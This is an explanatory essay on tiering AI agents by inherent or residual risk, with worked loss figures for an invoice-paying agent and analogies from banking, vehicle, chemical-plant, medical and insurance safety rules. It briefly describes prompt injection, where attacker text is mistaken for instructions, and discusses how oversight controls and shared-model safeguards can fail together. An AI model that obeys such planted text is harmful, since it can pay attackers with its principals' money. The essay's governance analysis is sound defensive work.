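# Should an AI agent's risk tier reflect what it could do, or the risk left after controls?

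## What inherent risk, residual risk and risk tiers are

A risk tier is a category that sets in advance how much testing, oversight and approval a system must have. Organisations that build or use AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions through tools such as payment software, can base the tier on either inherent risk or residual risk. Inherent risk is the harm possible if the controls around the agent fail. Residual risk is the harm the organisation still expects after accounting for those controls. A control, which AI laboratories usually call a safeguard, is any measure that makes a harm less likely or less severe.

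The choice matters most for a dangerous agent with good controls. An organisation that tiers by residual risk will give that agent a lighter tier, which seems fair and rewards whoever built the controls. But a lighter tier usually brings less testing and monitoring, so the organisation is less likely to notice if the controls stop working. How much harm this does depends on how well organisations judge their own controls.

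### What a tier fixes for an AI agent

There is no generally accepted definition of an AI agent. In its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) instead lists common features: an agent plans, decides and acts with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal set by a user. The agents it describes consist of a language model with instructions, a memory and tools that let the model search a database, edit a file or make a payment. If a chatbot gives a wrong account number, no money moves until somebody acts on it, but an agent with a payment tool may already have sent the money.

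IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space, which is what its tools and permissions let it do, from its autonomy, which is how much it decides for itself how to reach the goal. Autonomy depends partly on human oversight. People may approve every action, only the critical ones, or none, in which case they at most audit the agent's work afterwards.

A tier turns these matters into standing rules. Dayos, a Singapore automation company whose case IMDA describes, built an agent to handle its own internal IT requests. It scored each type of request on how bad an error would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a human could realistically review each step. Password resets and similar requests, about 60% of the total, went into the lowest tier, where the agent acts without an engineer once the user confirms, and a reviewer audits a sample of its recorded reasoning biweekly. For the middle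 tier, which includes diagnosing failed connections between systems, the agent proposes a fix and a qualified engineer signs off before anything runs. Dayos doesn't let the agent handle security changes or production deployments at all. Because Dayos assigned tiers to types of task, the same agent follows different rules for different tasks, while other organisations assign a single tier to the whole agent. Under either approach, the tier can also determine how thoroughly a team must test before launch and how senior the person approving the launch must be.

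### Capability and inherent risk

Capability is what a model can do, such as write working code or follow a long chain of instructions. Inherent risk depends on capability, but also on where an organisation uses the model and which systems it connects the model to. The factors that IMDA lists as raising the severity of a failure include access to sensitive data, permission to change records as well as read them, and actions that are hard to reverse. An agent can rebook a meeting it scheduled for the wrong hour, but it can't take back an email to an outside party. The likelihood of failure rises with autonomy, task complexity, and exposure to untrusted material such as web pages, where an attacker can plant text that the agent mistakes for instructions (a prompt injection). Scale also adds risk, because an agent can repeat an error faster than a supervisor can spot it.

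So a weak model can carry more risk than a strong one. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, gives an example in *Super Intelligence* (2026), its framework for examining banks' use of AI. The framework compares a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions with a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafts.

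Two imaginary agents at one company illustrate the difference. The notes agent runs on a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models available. It reads transcripts of routine internal meetings and drafts notes, which an employee corrects and files. It cannot send anything outside the company or change any other record. The invoice agent runs on a smaller, older model. It reads the invoices that suppliers email, matches each one to a purchase order and pays it from the company's bank account. Its controls are a cap on payment size, an automatic check for duplicates and changed account details, and an employee who approves anything unusual.

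When the notes agent makes a mistake, an employee usually just has to correct a paragraph. The invoice agent can pay a stranger and keep doing so until someone checks. It also reads documents from outsiders all day, some of whom may want to trick it.

The more permissions an agent has, the smaller the gap between its capability and its inherent risk. Some agents are given a whole computer and browser, and IMDA notes that they can do anything a person could do with them. The main limit on the harm such an agent could cause is the model's ability.

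### From inherent to residual risk

Control effectiveness is the share of inherent risk that an assessor judges a control to remove, expressed as a number between 0 and 1. The relation between the three quantities is then

residual risk = inherent risk × (1 − control effectiveness)

Suppose a process would lose an average of $200,000 a year without controls, and the assessor judges that the controls remove 80% of that loss. The residual risk is $200,000 × 0.2, or $40,000 a year. Residual risk equals inherent risk when the controls' effectiveness is 0 and falls to zero when it is 1, though few controls justify a rating of 1.

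The single number for effectiveness covers several things. Inherent risk combines likelihood and severity, and a control may reduce either one. The employee who approves unusual payments makes a wrong payment less likely, while the ceiling makes it smaller. A control can also be well designed but work poorly in practice, as when the employee approves every request without checking it. In its *Wolfsberg FAQs on Risk Assessments for ML, Sanctions and Bribery & Corruption* (2015; ML stands for money laundering), the Wolfsberg Group, an association of large international banks, therefore asks assessors to judge both design and operation. It also gives no credit for unfinished repairs, so the residual rating stays the same until the next assessment finds the fix in place and working.

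Most real assessments contain no dollar figures. *Risk and Control Self Assessment*, a guide from the Institute of Operational Risk, a professional body, says that assessors usually score likelihood and impact on scales of 1 to 3 or 1 to 5. They rate each control on a similar scale, for example "substantial", "adequate" or "requires improvement". These scales are ordinal, which means that a 2 is more than a 1 by an unknown amount. Multiplying such scores has no strict meaning, so assessors get from inherent to residual risk with a lookup table or by judgement. The tables imitate the logic of the formula, which also shows which inputs the result is sensitive to.

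The Institute of Operational Risk considers residual risk easier to assess than inherent risk, because it is the exposure an organisation currently has and past losses can support the estimate. This reasoning is convincing for a process that has run for years under the same controls, but a new AI agent has no loss history. Its owner has to guess the inherent risk and apply the formula, so the residual figure can be no more accurate than the estimate of control effectiveness used to calculate it.

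### Which controls "before controls" leaves out

Inherent risk is the risk before controls, but definitions differ on which controls are excluded. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, calls it "the risk before controls are considered" in the *Operational risk* (2026) chapter of its guidelines, without specifying which controls. The Institute of Operational Risk defines it more strictly as exposure "with no controls applied", and the Wolfsberg Group likewise assumes no control environment. Under the Australian government's guidance for its agencies, *Inherent risk assessment*, inherent risk is instead the level before "additional or new controls", and the assessor assumes that "existing baseline or standard controls" are already working. Residual risk is what remains after those additional or new controls.

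The two readings can produce different ratings for the invoice agent. A strict assessor ignores the payment ceiling, the human approver and the monthly reconciliation, which the finance department was doing long before the agent arrived. An assessor who follows the Australian wording ignores only the controls that the company added for the agent, and still counts the reconciliation and the department's other standard practices. The second assessor may well give the agent a lower inherent rating. An organisation that then tiers by inherent risk has credited its older controls without checking whether they suit the new use. A monthly reconciliation that catches a clerk's occasional slip may come too late for software that pays invoices around the clock.

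The strict rating also has drawbacks. The Institute of Operational Risk concedes that risks rarely exist without any controls, which makes the rating theoretical and easy to set too high or too low. Taken literally, it means rating the invoice agent as if the company had no passwords and no accountants. Almost anything that handles money looks severe under that assumption, and a rating that is high for everything is of little use for sorting.

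Permissions make inherent risk harder to separate from controls for AI agents than for most bank processes. IMDA counts the scope of an agent's actions among the factors that determine its risk, but it also lists access restrictions among the controls. The notes agent's lack of an email tool could therefore be a reason to rate its inherent risk as low, or it could be a control that somebody might undo next week. A workable convention is to base inherent risk on the tools and credentials the agent has been given, and to treat anything that filters or checks their use as a control. This works only while the agent's actual permissions match the documented ones, and a change to them should trigger a new rating.

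Inherent risk is therefore best understood as the likelihood and severity of harm before counting *the controls under assessment*. The assessor should list next to the rating any controls assumed to be in place. Without that list, two organisations can both report "high inherent risk" and mean different things.

### Four rules for setting the tier

An inherent-only rule sets the tier from inherent risk, and no control can lower it. A residual-only rule sets the tier from residual risk alone. A two-rating rule has the organisation record both risks and use each for different decisions, for instance inherent risk for the depth of testing and residual risk for permission to go live. A capped-credit rule lets controls lower the tier only by a fixed amount, and only if someone independent has tested them.

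The cap has a precedent in banking. Under one of the Wolfsberg Group's sample rules for money-laundering assessments, a business with high inherent risk can never get a low residual rating, however strong its controls. On a scale of low, moderate and high, controls can therefore lower that business's rating by at most one step. The Wolfsberg version has looser evidence requirements, since a business unit may rate its own controls and independent challenge is optional.

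All four approaches should put the notes agent in a low tier, but they treat the invoice agent differently. An inherent-only rule keeps it in a high tier whatever controls the company builds, which is safe but gives the company little reason to build them. A residual-only rule can put it in the same tier as the notes agent if the company rates its own controls highly enough. Capped credit lowers its rating by the fixed amount, and no further, once an independent tester has examined the controls. Two ratings would let the company deploy it on the basis of its controls while continuing to test it as a high-risk system.

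### How a bank rates its own risks and controls

Banks have long faced the same choice in managing operational risk, the risk of loss from failed processes, people or systems, or from external events. Their usual tool is the risk and control self-assessment (RCSA), in which business units rate their own risks and controls. The Institute of Operational Risk favours doing this in a workshop, ideally with six to eight people, including the manager who owns the risk, the people who run the controls, and an observer from outside the unit who speaks only when a rating looks too high or too low. The group first rates inherent risk. It then lists the controls, judges how well each one works, agrees on a residual rating and decides what to fix. Most organisations repeat the exercise every year. The Institute warns that one person working alone is very likely to produce a biased result, and that managers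 may dominate a workshop or adjust a rating to influence a budget. The Basel Committee also expects a separate risk department to challenge the unit's ratings and independent reviewers, such as internal auditors, to examine the whole system.

This practice has a long record. The Basel Committee introduced its principles for managing operational risk in 2003 and revised them in 2011 and 2021, according to the Financial Stability Institute (FSI) in *Principles for Sound Management of Operational Risk (PSMOR)* (2023). Many banks also keep databases of loss events (operational failures that cost the bank money), with dates and amounts. A bank can therefore compare the ratings its units gave in advance with the losses that followed, and the Basel Committee suggests doing so to check whether the self-assessments work. AI agents are too new to have a comparable history.

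Much of the record comes from banks describing themselves, which is a weakness. In 2014, the Basel Committee reviewed 60 systemically important banks in 20 jurisdictions using a questionnaire on which the banks assessed their own compliance. Even so, according to the FSI, the review indicated that several of the principles were not adequately in place.

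## How errors in control ratings move a tier

When an organisation tiers by residual risk, a small error in its rating of the controls can put an agent in the wrong tier. The better the controls seem, the smaller the error needed to misplace the agent. To see why, suppose the company that uses the notes agent and the invoice agent sets three tiers by expected yearly loss: low for less than $100,000, medium for $100,000 to $1 million, and high for anything above that.

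### Two agents with the same residual risk

The notes agent has an inherent risk of $50,000 a year and no added controls, so its residual risk is also $50,000. The invoice agent has an inherent risk of $5 million a year. That figure already allows for the cap on payment size, so the remaining controls to assess are the automatic check and the employee who approves unusual payments. Each misses 10% of wrong payments. If they miss independently, 10% × 10% = 1% of wrong payments get past both. Together they are then 99% effective, and the invoice agent's residual risk is $5 million × 0.01, or $50,000.

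A residual-only rule puts both agents in the low tier because each costs the company $50,000 on average. But the invoice agent's average cost would rise to $5 million if both of its controls stopped working, while the notes agent's doesn't depend on any added control.

For the invoice agent, each percentage point of control effectiveness changes the expected loss by $50,000 a year. At 95% effectiveness, the expected loss is $250,000, five times what the company recorded, and at 90% it is $500,000. The agent belongs in the low tier only if its controls are more than 98% effective. Few assessors could tell 98% from 95%, and a scale such as "substantial", "adequate" and "requires improvement" would probably give both the top rating.

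Testing can miss such an error. Suppose each control really misses 15% of wrong payments. Then 2.25% get past both, and the expected loss is $112,500, which is enough for the medium tier. A tester who sends 100 fake invoices past one of these controls should expect 15 to get through. About one time in ten, though, 10 or fewer will get through by chance, and the tester will report that the control is as good as the company thought.

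Controls can also work well and then stop. Say a software update switches off both of the invoice agent's controls, and nobody notices for a month. Eleven months at the usual rate cost about $45,800 and the twelfth costs about $416,700, for a total of $462,500. A four-day outage would push the yearly figure above $100,000.

| Invoice agent's controls | Expected yearly loss | Inherent-only | Residual-only | Two-rating | Capped-credit |
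|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% effective | $50,000 | High | Low | High for testing, low for launch | Medium |
| 95% effective | $250,000 | High | Medium | High for testing, medium for launch | Medium |
| 90% effective | $500,000 | High | Medium | High for testing, medium for launch | Medium |
| 99% effective, off for one month | $462,500 | High | Medium | High for testing, medium for launch | Medium |

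The capped-credit column assumes that controls can lower the tier by one step and that an independent tester has examined them. Without that test, the agent stays in the high tier. The notes agent is in the low tier under every rule.

The residual-only column shows the tier the agent would get if the company knew the true figure, so it makes the rule look better than it would in practice. A company that still believes the figure is 99% will leave the agent in the low tier on every row.

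### When both controls fail together

The 1% figure assumed that the check and the employee fail independently. A common-cause failure is one fault that disables several controls at once, and even a few of these change the result. Engineers often estimate the effect by splitting each control's failures into a shared part and an independent part. If *b* is the shared fraction and each control fails 10% of the time, then

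joint failure ≈ *b* × 10% + ((1 − *b*) × 10%)²

If a tenth of each control's failures are shared, both controls miss 1% + 0.81%, or about 1.8%, of wrong payments, and the expected loss is $90,500. The agent is then barely in the low tier, and it moves out once the shared fraction passes about 12%. If half the failures are shared, both controls miss 5.25% of wrong payments and the expected loss is $262,500. Each control still misses exactly 10% of wrong payments in all these cases, so a company that tests them one at a time won't detect the shared failures.

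Shared failures are easy to build in by accident. The check and the employee may both compare an invoice with the same supplier record, so a fraudster who gets that record changed can get past both. The problem may be worse if the employee sees only the payments that the check flags as unusual, because a payment that the check misses then never reaches a human. The employee's review adds nothing for those payments, so the chance that both controls fail is 10% and the expected loss is $500,000. Sending the employee a random sample of unflagged payments would restore some of the independence. AI safeguards that run on the same underlying model could have a similar problem, since they may miss the same things.

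IEC 61511, the International Electrotechnical Commission's safety standard for chemical plants, refineries and similar sites, addresses such links. It requires designers to consider how independent the layers of protection are, how much they differ in kind, whether they are physically separate, and what single cause could defeat several of them (IEC, 2003). Its example is a plant where the same thing might plug both the relief valves and the sensors.

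Mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis had a comparable weakness on a far larger scale. Banks pooled mortgages and sold the income in slices, and investors in the senior slice were paid first. That slice loses money only if a great many borrowers default at once, so its rating depends on how closely the rater thinks defaults are linked. If 100 borrowers each have a 10% chance of default and are independent, the chance that more than 20 default is less than 0.1%. If they all default together or not at all, the chance is 10%. By assuming that defaults were nearly independent, raters could give a top rating to a security backed by doubtful loans. That assumption proved wrong when house prices fell and borrowers defaulted together.

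Michael Hsu, a former head of the OCC, writes in an essay for the Systemic Risk Centre (2025) that investors and regulators for a time treated everything with an AAA rating as equally low in risk. That included company bonds, the senior slices of pools of good mortgages, and the senior slices of pools of other, riskier securities. Hsu thinks this contributed significantly to the crisis. Putting both the notes agent and the invoice agent in a low tier is the same kind of mistake. The comparison has limits, since a mortgage pool holds many loans with a payment history, while a new agent has two or three controls and no history.

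### How a low tier can weaken its own controls

If an agent's tier depends only on the risk left after controls, good controls lower the tier, and those controls are then tested less strictly. With less testing, the controls can weaken, leaving the agent in a tier that is too low.

Suppose the company tests controls monthly in the high and medium tiers but only yearly in the low tier. Suppose also that about once in ten years a fault disables both of the invoice agent's controls, and nobody notices until the next test. With monthly tests, the fault lasts half a month on average and adds about $21,000 to the expected yearly loss. The total is about $71,000, and the agent qualifies for the low tier. With yearly tests, the fault lasts six months on average and adds $247,500. The total is then $297,500, and the agent no longer qualifies. Moving it up to medium brings back the monthly tests, so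 it qualifies for the low tier again. Neither tier is stable, because the agent qualifies for the low tier only if it is tested monthly, and the company tests monthly only in the higher tiers.

A low tier can also encourage people to use the agent more. Hsu observes that classification errors can compound, because a reassuring category gives people an incentive to put more into it. At the company, another department may ask to run its own invoices through the "low-risk" agent with little review. That would double the inherent risk while people keep citing the old residual figure.

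A company that tiers by residual risk alone could break the loop by continuing to test important controls whatever the tier. But it would then have to decide which controls are important. The natural measure is how much harm each control prevents, which requires an estimate of inherent risk, so in practice the company would be using both ratings.

It must also be possible for a control to fail its tests. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, warn about "paper safety", where a written safety argument becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what its writers already believed. They want frontier AI developers to maintain safety arguments from a system's design to its retirement, and they criticise work that concentrates on the decision to deploy. A control rating that a company sets at launch and never revisits has the same defect.

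### The case for residual risk

There is still a strong case for tiering by residual risk. A company with both agents will lose about $50,000 a year to each. If it spends ten times as much on overseeing the invoice agent, the extra money goes toward losses that its controls already prevent.

This argument is right when past losses support the residual figure. The invoice agent has no loss record yet, so its $50,000 is a forecast that depends on the two failure rates and on the failures being independent. Testing is partly meant to check that forecast, so using it to decide how much testing to do assumes that the forecast is accurate.

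A company can also use residual risk to direct effort to where losses are likely. Suppose a third agent issues customer refunds, with an inherent risk of $800,000 and no controls. It ranks below the invoice agent on inherent risk alone, although the company should expect it to lose 16 times as much. The company should therefore build its next control for the refund agent. But the existing controls to test are the invoice agent's, which prevent $4.95 million of losses a year. That amount is the difference between the invoice agent's inherent and residual risk, so a company that records only one of them can't calculate it.

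The choice of rule also affects incentives. An inherent-only rule gives the invoice agent's team little reason to add a second control. A residual-only rule does give it a reason, but it rewards a high control rating, which is easier to get by persuading the assessor than by improving the control. Banks have often rated their own controls more highly than outsiders did. Independent testing brings ratings closer to how well the controls work. An inherent-only rule still gives a team reason to make its agent less dangerous, because that lowers the tier. If the invoice agent could pay only suppliers on a list that it has no permission to change, its inherent risk would fall, at least under the convention that counts an agent's permissions as part of inherent risk.

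The most damaging criticism is that ratings of inherent risk are unreliable. *Using the FAIR Model to Measure Inherent Risk*, a post from the FAIR Institute, which promotes a method for expressing risk in money called Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR), compares a financial firm's cash management with its headquarters cafeteria. A cafeteria with no controls would have no sanitation, no refrigeration and no check on who gets hired as a cook, and people could die, yet everyone assumes that cash management has more inherent risk. By that standard almost every process in a company is high-risk, and the top tier fills up. The post also reports that when people are asked to describe the "no controls" version of a process they have rated, they always include some controls, such as personnel rules or building security. The control ratings are then unreliable too, because nobody knows what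 baseline they start from.

Jack Jones, who created the FAIR method, later tried to make the strict definition workable. For a ransomware attack, his *A Solution for Measuring Inherent Risk* suggests assuming that an attack within the year is certain and that the company has no backups or paper records. The loss is then roughly the value of the whole business. Jones concedes that many other scenarios would produce the same figure, and offers the alternative of adding up the worst-case losses from an ordinary FAIR analysis. His concession supports the complaint about crowding, since a measure that gives many risks the same value can't rank them.

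The criticism defeats the strict definition, but there is a simpler fix. The FAIR Institute's post proposes redefining inherent risk as the risk "when key controls fail", an idea that its *Take another look at inherent risk* credits to Jones. The assessor starts from the current situation, picks out the most important controls, and repeats the analysis without them, singly or in groups. For the invoice agent, the expected loss is $500,000 if either the check or the employee is removed, and $5 million if both are. The assessor doesn't have to imagine the company without any accountants. Causal Capital's *Inherent vs residual exposure* (2012) similarly argues that analysts who reject inherent risk as too hard to assess can model how it interacts with residual risk without asking staff to picture every control failing at once.

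The repaired definition suits tiering better than the strict one because it measures dependence on particular controls. However, someone must judge which controls are "key", and a team that wants a lower rating can leave one off the list, which is another reason to publish the list beside the rating.

### Car safety: the hazard decides how good the control must be

Among safety engineering standards, ISO 26262, the international standard for functional safety in road vehicles, comes closest to rating inherent risk alone. Engineers rate each hazard on how severe the injuries could be, how often the situation arises, and how likely the driver or others nearby are to avoid an accident. From these ratings, they assign the hazard one of four Automotive Safety Integrity Levels, from A for the least risk to D for the most, or no level.

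Engineers make this rating without counting the safety mechanisms inside the system they are analysing. *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (Bagschik, Reschka and colleagues, 2018) applies ISO 26262 to a driverless truck that shields road workers on the hard shoulder of a motorway. It quotes the standard's instruction that safety mechanisms engineers plan to add, or have already used in an earlier version, "shall not be considered". *Deriving a representative variant for the functional safety development according to ISO 26262* (Schranner, Abassi Misheni and Warnecke, 2020) reads the standard the same way, and adds that engineers in reasonable doubt about a rating must choose the higher one.

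The level then passes to the safeguard. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) explains that every safety requirement engineers derive from the hazard inherits its level, which sets how rigorous the testing and documentation must be. For software that handles errors, the standard strongly recommends a design that degrades gracefully at level C, and adds an independent parallel system at level D. A dangerous hazard thus leads to more testing of the control, the reverse of the loop in the invoice agent's case. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) goes further and uses the unmitigated risk to calculate numerical targets for the mitigation. It also requires data to support the residual risk analysis, especially for high-risk scenarios.

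A serious objection to inherent-only tiers is that they don't show an approver whether an agent is safe to launch. An invoice agent is rated "high" whether it has excellent controls or none. Under ISO 26262, the rating sets the standard that the safeguards have to meet, and a separate validation at the end checks whether the finished vehicle achieves its safety goals. A company that copied only the rating step would have a cautious tier that was little help in deciding whether to launch.

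Companies are still under pressure to rate low when they leave out internal controls. Schranner and colleagues cite earlier work which found that higher levels cost so much more that the industry is always pushed towards lower ones. That pressure then affects the other inputs. Bagschik and colleagues point out that engineers who describe driving situations in great detail make each one look rarer, which lowers its level. A company could do the same with the invoice agent by dividing its $5 million among 60 suppliers and rating each supplier as a separate risk of about $83,000, which would put all 60 in the low tier.

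The standard also lowers a hazard's rating when someone outside the system, such as the driver, can easily control it. That reduction is smaller when a vehicle has no driver. An agent that acts without approval should lose the reduction for the same reason.

### Chemical plants: limited credit for ordinary controls

IEC 61511 takes a middle course similar to the capped-credit rule. It distinguishes purpose-built safety systems from the ordinary control system, which keeps temperatures, pressures and flows in range. Engineers may credit the ordinary system with reducing risk, but only by a limited factor. Ed Marszal, who sits on a committee that develops the standard, explains on the podcast of his consultancy, Kenexis, that the IEC required this factor to be below 10 in 2003 and allows up to 10 in the current edition. A factor of 10 is equivalent to 90% effectiveness in the worked example.

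Marszal illustrates the rule with a fired heater, where liquid flows through tubes inside a furnace. If the flow drops, the tubes overheat and may burst, and if they hold hydrogen or toxic gas under pressure, people can die. The safety system can cut the fuel completely, but restarting the heater is slow and expensive, so many companies let the ordinary control system turn the flame down to a minimum first. This makes the plant safer, and the companies want credit for it. They can claim a factor of 10 at most, and only if the equipment can achieve that with the testing it gets. They must also document the function, test it at suitable intervals, protect it from tampering and control any changes to it. Taking credit for a control increases the work the company must do on it, so the circularity doesn't arise.

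The independence rules are just as relevant to agents. In the heater example, the ordinary control system might cause the loss of flow, carry the alarm that warns the operator, and turn down the flame. The standard allows that system at most two of these three roles in one accident scenario. Marszal also advises against counting a control loop as protection when its own failure started the problem. An automatic invoice check that runs on the same platform as the agent would deserve similar suspicion.

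The Health and Safety Laboratory (2016), part of Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), also applies the limit to human controls, because it counts operator actions as part of the ordinary control system. HSE itself puts the typical chance that an operator in a well-designed system fails to act correctly at 1 in 10. The best achievable is 1 in 100, which requires exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training. The 10% miss rate for the employee who approves invoices is therefore ordinary by industrial standards. An employee who approves hundreds of payments a week and almost never finds a bad one may well miss more.

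If the company gave the invoice agent's controls a single tenfold credit, its $5 million risk would fall to $500,000 and the agent would be in the medium tier. This matches the table because the company's tier boundaries are also a factor of ten apart. The two kinds of cap can give different results, though, and a cap expressed as a factor is stricter with the most dangerous agents. For example, an agent with an inherent risk of $20 million would stay high after a tenfold credit, at $2 million, but a rule that allows one step down would make it medium.

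Any cap is somewhat arbitrary, and a company with superb controls gets no more credit than one with decent controls. IEC 61511 partly addresses this by making the cap depend on evidence. A company can claim more than a factor of 10 for its control system if it designs that system to the full standard. For safety functions at the highest level, it must either demonstrate explicitly, through analysis and testing, that they meet their target, or have extensive operating experience and enough failure data. Even then, designers should first consider making the process itself less hazardous.

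### Medical software: credit for controls outside the system

The IEC has given controls more credit in medicine. IEC 62304 sorts medical device software into classes A, B and C. The class determines how much verification, documentation and review the software gets, according to MathWorks' *IEC 62304*. The IEC's 2015 amendment to the standard, *Medical device software*, introduced what it calls a "risk-based approach" to these classes. Under the new wording, given in Matrix Requirements' *IEC 62304 2015*, software that can contribute to a dangerous situation may still be class A if controls outside the software keep the risk acceptable.

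The order of the steps provides some protection against rating errors. In the decision tree that LDRA's *IEC 62304 Technical Briefing* reproduces, all software starts in class C, the strictest. The manufacturer then asks whether a failure could lead to a hazardous situation, and how effective the external controls are. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the software is B or C depending on how badly it could hurt someone. If the manufacturer does no analysis, the software stays in class C.

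This is close to a residual-only rule, but only "external" controls count. Matrix Requirements gives the examples of a hardware control, or class B or C software on a separate processor. Software used as a control must itself meet a demanding class, so some of the scrutiny moves to the control. For the invoice agent, a check inside the bank's payment system could count, but not an instruction telling the model to watch for fraud. If the company then moved the agent to a lower tier, it would have to assign the high tier to the check.

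Under the rule, the class still depends heavily on one judgement about the external control, and a planned revision may make that judgement matter more. The draft second edition replaces the three classes with two levels, according to NSF's *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025). Level I roughly corresponds to class A, and level II covers B and C. IntuitionLabs' *IEC 62304 Edition 2* (2026) notes that it was still a draft in October 2026. If the final text keeps the credit for external controls, one such control could decide whether software is level I or level II.

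### Property insurance: estimates with protection working and failed

Property insurers use both kinds of rating. Before insuring a factory against fire, an underwriter may look at several estimates of the same loss, each with different assumptions about what works. *6 Fire Loss Scenarios to Review Before It's Too Late* (Korn, 2018) describes the usual ones. The normal loss expectancy assumes that all fire protection operates as it should. The probable maximum loss typically assumes that one sprinkler system is impaired, for instance by a closed valve. The maximum foreseeable loss assumes that the sprinklers don't work, the fire brigade doesn't come, and the fire burns until it reaches a substantial firewall or a wide gap, or runs out of fuel. Underwriters use these figures to decide how much cover to offer, how much of the risk to pass on to other insurers, and what to charge.

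These estimates cover the damage from a single fire, and the $5 million for the invoice agent is a yearly average, but the same method works for both. Even the most pessimistic of the three fire estimates assumes the firewall holds, because a wall works without anyone switching it on. For the invoice agent, a company could similarly assume that the check and the employee both fail, but still count on the agent's bank account never holding more than a week's payments.

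Korn notes that all three estimates can equal the full value of the property for an unsprinklered wooden building. As with the notes agent, there is no protection to lose. The estimates diverge when a building is well protected, and underwriters who specialise in such buildings tend to rely on the maximum foreseeable loss. They usually offer more cover on each building, so they have more to lose if the sprinklers fail. A residual-only rule does the opposite and gives the least weight to control failure where the controls appear to be best.

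Sølvsten and Herwig (2022), in *The great confusion in loss estimation*, compare nine terms insurers commonly use for estimated loss and find no shared standard. Their definition of maximum foreseeable loss is milder than Korn's because it allows for protection that merely starts late. They also find that estimates depend heavily on the estimator's experience.

Keeping two ratings takes more work than keeping one, and the approval to launch still depends on the residual figure. If the company wrongly believes that the invoice agent's controls are 99% effective, it will launch the agent under either a two-rating rule or a residual-only rule. But under the two-rating rule, it will keep testing the controls after launch as a $5 million risk requires, so it has a better chance of discovering that they are only 90% effective.

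## How bank supervisors and governments tier AI systems

Official rules for AI usually mix inherent and residual risk. The OCC's recent framework for banks' use of AI, for example, includes a control among its suggested criteria for rating an agent.

### The OCC's framework for AI agents

The OCC issued the framework on 4 November 2026 as Bulletin 2026-54. Its title uses "super intelligence", the US government's new term for artificial intelligence. The framework is for examiners, the officials who inspect banks, and covers AI in areas such as payments, credit decisions and fraud detection. Its sixteen components range from data governance to internal audit, and each describes what an examiner might consider.

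Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, points out that the OCC's framework creates no supervisory expectations or enforceable requirements. The OCC also tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk. Still, the framework shows banks what examiners may ask about, so banks will probably prepare answers.

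The OCC suggests that controls could become stricter as the potential consequences of an agent's failure or misuse grow. A bank may classify an agent by those consequences, by "transfer of agency" (roughly, how far people hand decisions over to the system), and by how much human oversight it has. Consequences are part of inherent risk, but human oversight is a control, so a bank that counts oversight when classifying an agent is giving credit for it, perhaps before anyone has tested it.

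Suppose the only control on the invoice agent is an employee who must approve each payment and misses 10% of the wrong ones. The expected loss falls from $5 million to $500,000 a year, and the agent moves from the high tier to the medium one. But the OCC also suggests matching the level of human involvement to an agent's consequences, autonomy, reversibility and volume of work. The company might decide that a medium-tier agent no longer needs someone to approve each payment (a "human in the loop"), only someone to monitor it and step in when needed (a "human on the loop"). If that person stops half of the wrong payments, the expected loss is $2.5 million and the agent belongs in the high tier again. The medium tier is unstable because it leads the company to weaken the control that put the agent there, as happened when the company tested its controls less often in the low tier.

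The framework's component on risk classification may avoid part of this problem. In Morrison Foerster's summary, classification may depend on the consequences of failure and the transfer of agency, with no mention of oversight. A bank could consider factors such as reversibility, financial impact, data sensitivity and the scope of the agent's permissions. This is closer to rating inherent risk. However, oversight can still affect the classification, because a bank that requires approval for every payment has arguably transferred less agency than one that doesn't.

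A bank could avoid this by rating each agent as if the approver said yes to everything, and recording the approver as a control beside the rating, as under a two-rating rule.

Other parts of the framework would help keep a rating current. A bank may document which data and systems an agent can use and which actions it can take, and reassess the agent after a material change. Monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. The OCC also provides an illustrative method for sorting agents into defined tiers, but banks are free to use their own.

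### The gap in the April 2026 guidance

On 17 April 2026 the US Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced their main guidance on models, which dated from 2011. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The OCC issued the same text as Bulletin 2026-13.

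The guidance also excludes deterministic, rules-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. It therefore covers neither the invoice agent, which runs on a language model, nor the simple rules-based agent in the OCC's example.

Under a footnote, banks were to rely on their own risk management for anything outside the guidance. An opinion article in the trade newspaper American Banker agreed that the 2011 guidance suited language models badly, but objected to removing it without a replacement. The OCC and the Federal Reserve had nonetheless made AI a topic in every routine examination, mostly to gather facts, according to a Reuters report cited in Quartz (Tolomia, 2026). The OCC (2026) had said in April that the agencies would also publicly request information on banks' use of AI, including agents. The November framework gave OCC examiners something more specific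 to work from.

It describes some principles of model risk management as useful for agents too, so the April guidance is still relevant to tiering. Under that guidance, a bank judges a model's materiality from its exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much the bank's decisions depend on the model's output, measured, for instance, by the size of the loan portfolio it affects. Purpose includes whether the model helps the bank meet a regulatory requirement. Material models warrant more rigorous oversight. For an immaterial model, a bank may do little more than list it, monitor its performance and watch for changes that would make it material.

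Materiality works much like a rule based only on inherent risk, because adding a control does not shrink a loan portfolio or change what a model is for. However, the agencies describe materiality as one consideration and leave banks to design their own systems.

The agencies use "inherent risk" to mean something narrower than the harm possible before controls. In their guidance, a model's inherent risk reflects its complexity, its assumptions, the quality of its inputs and the limits of its data, which is roughly how prone the model is to being wrong. A simple, well-built model that prices every mortgage a bank sells could have low inherent risk and very high materiality. "Low inherent risk" in a bank's list of models may have either meaning, so it is worth checking which one the bank intends.

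The Federal Reserve also separates permission to use a model from how material the model is. Banks generally validate a model before using it, but an urgent business need may justify using it sooner. The bank should then consider controls such as limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely. These controls may justify an early launch, but they don't make the model less material or remove the need to validate it.

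Under the guidance, banks should also assess risk in aggregate, because several models may rely on the same data or assumptions and go wrong together. Tiering agents one at a time can miss this shared risk. If ten departments each run a small agent on the same underlying model, one fault could affect all ten, even though each agent belongs in the low tier by itself.

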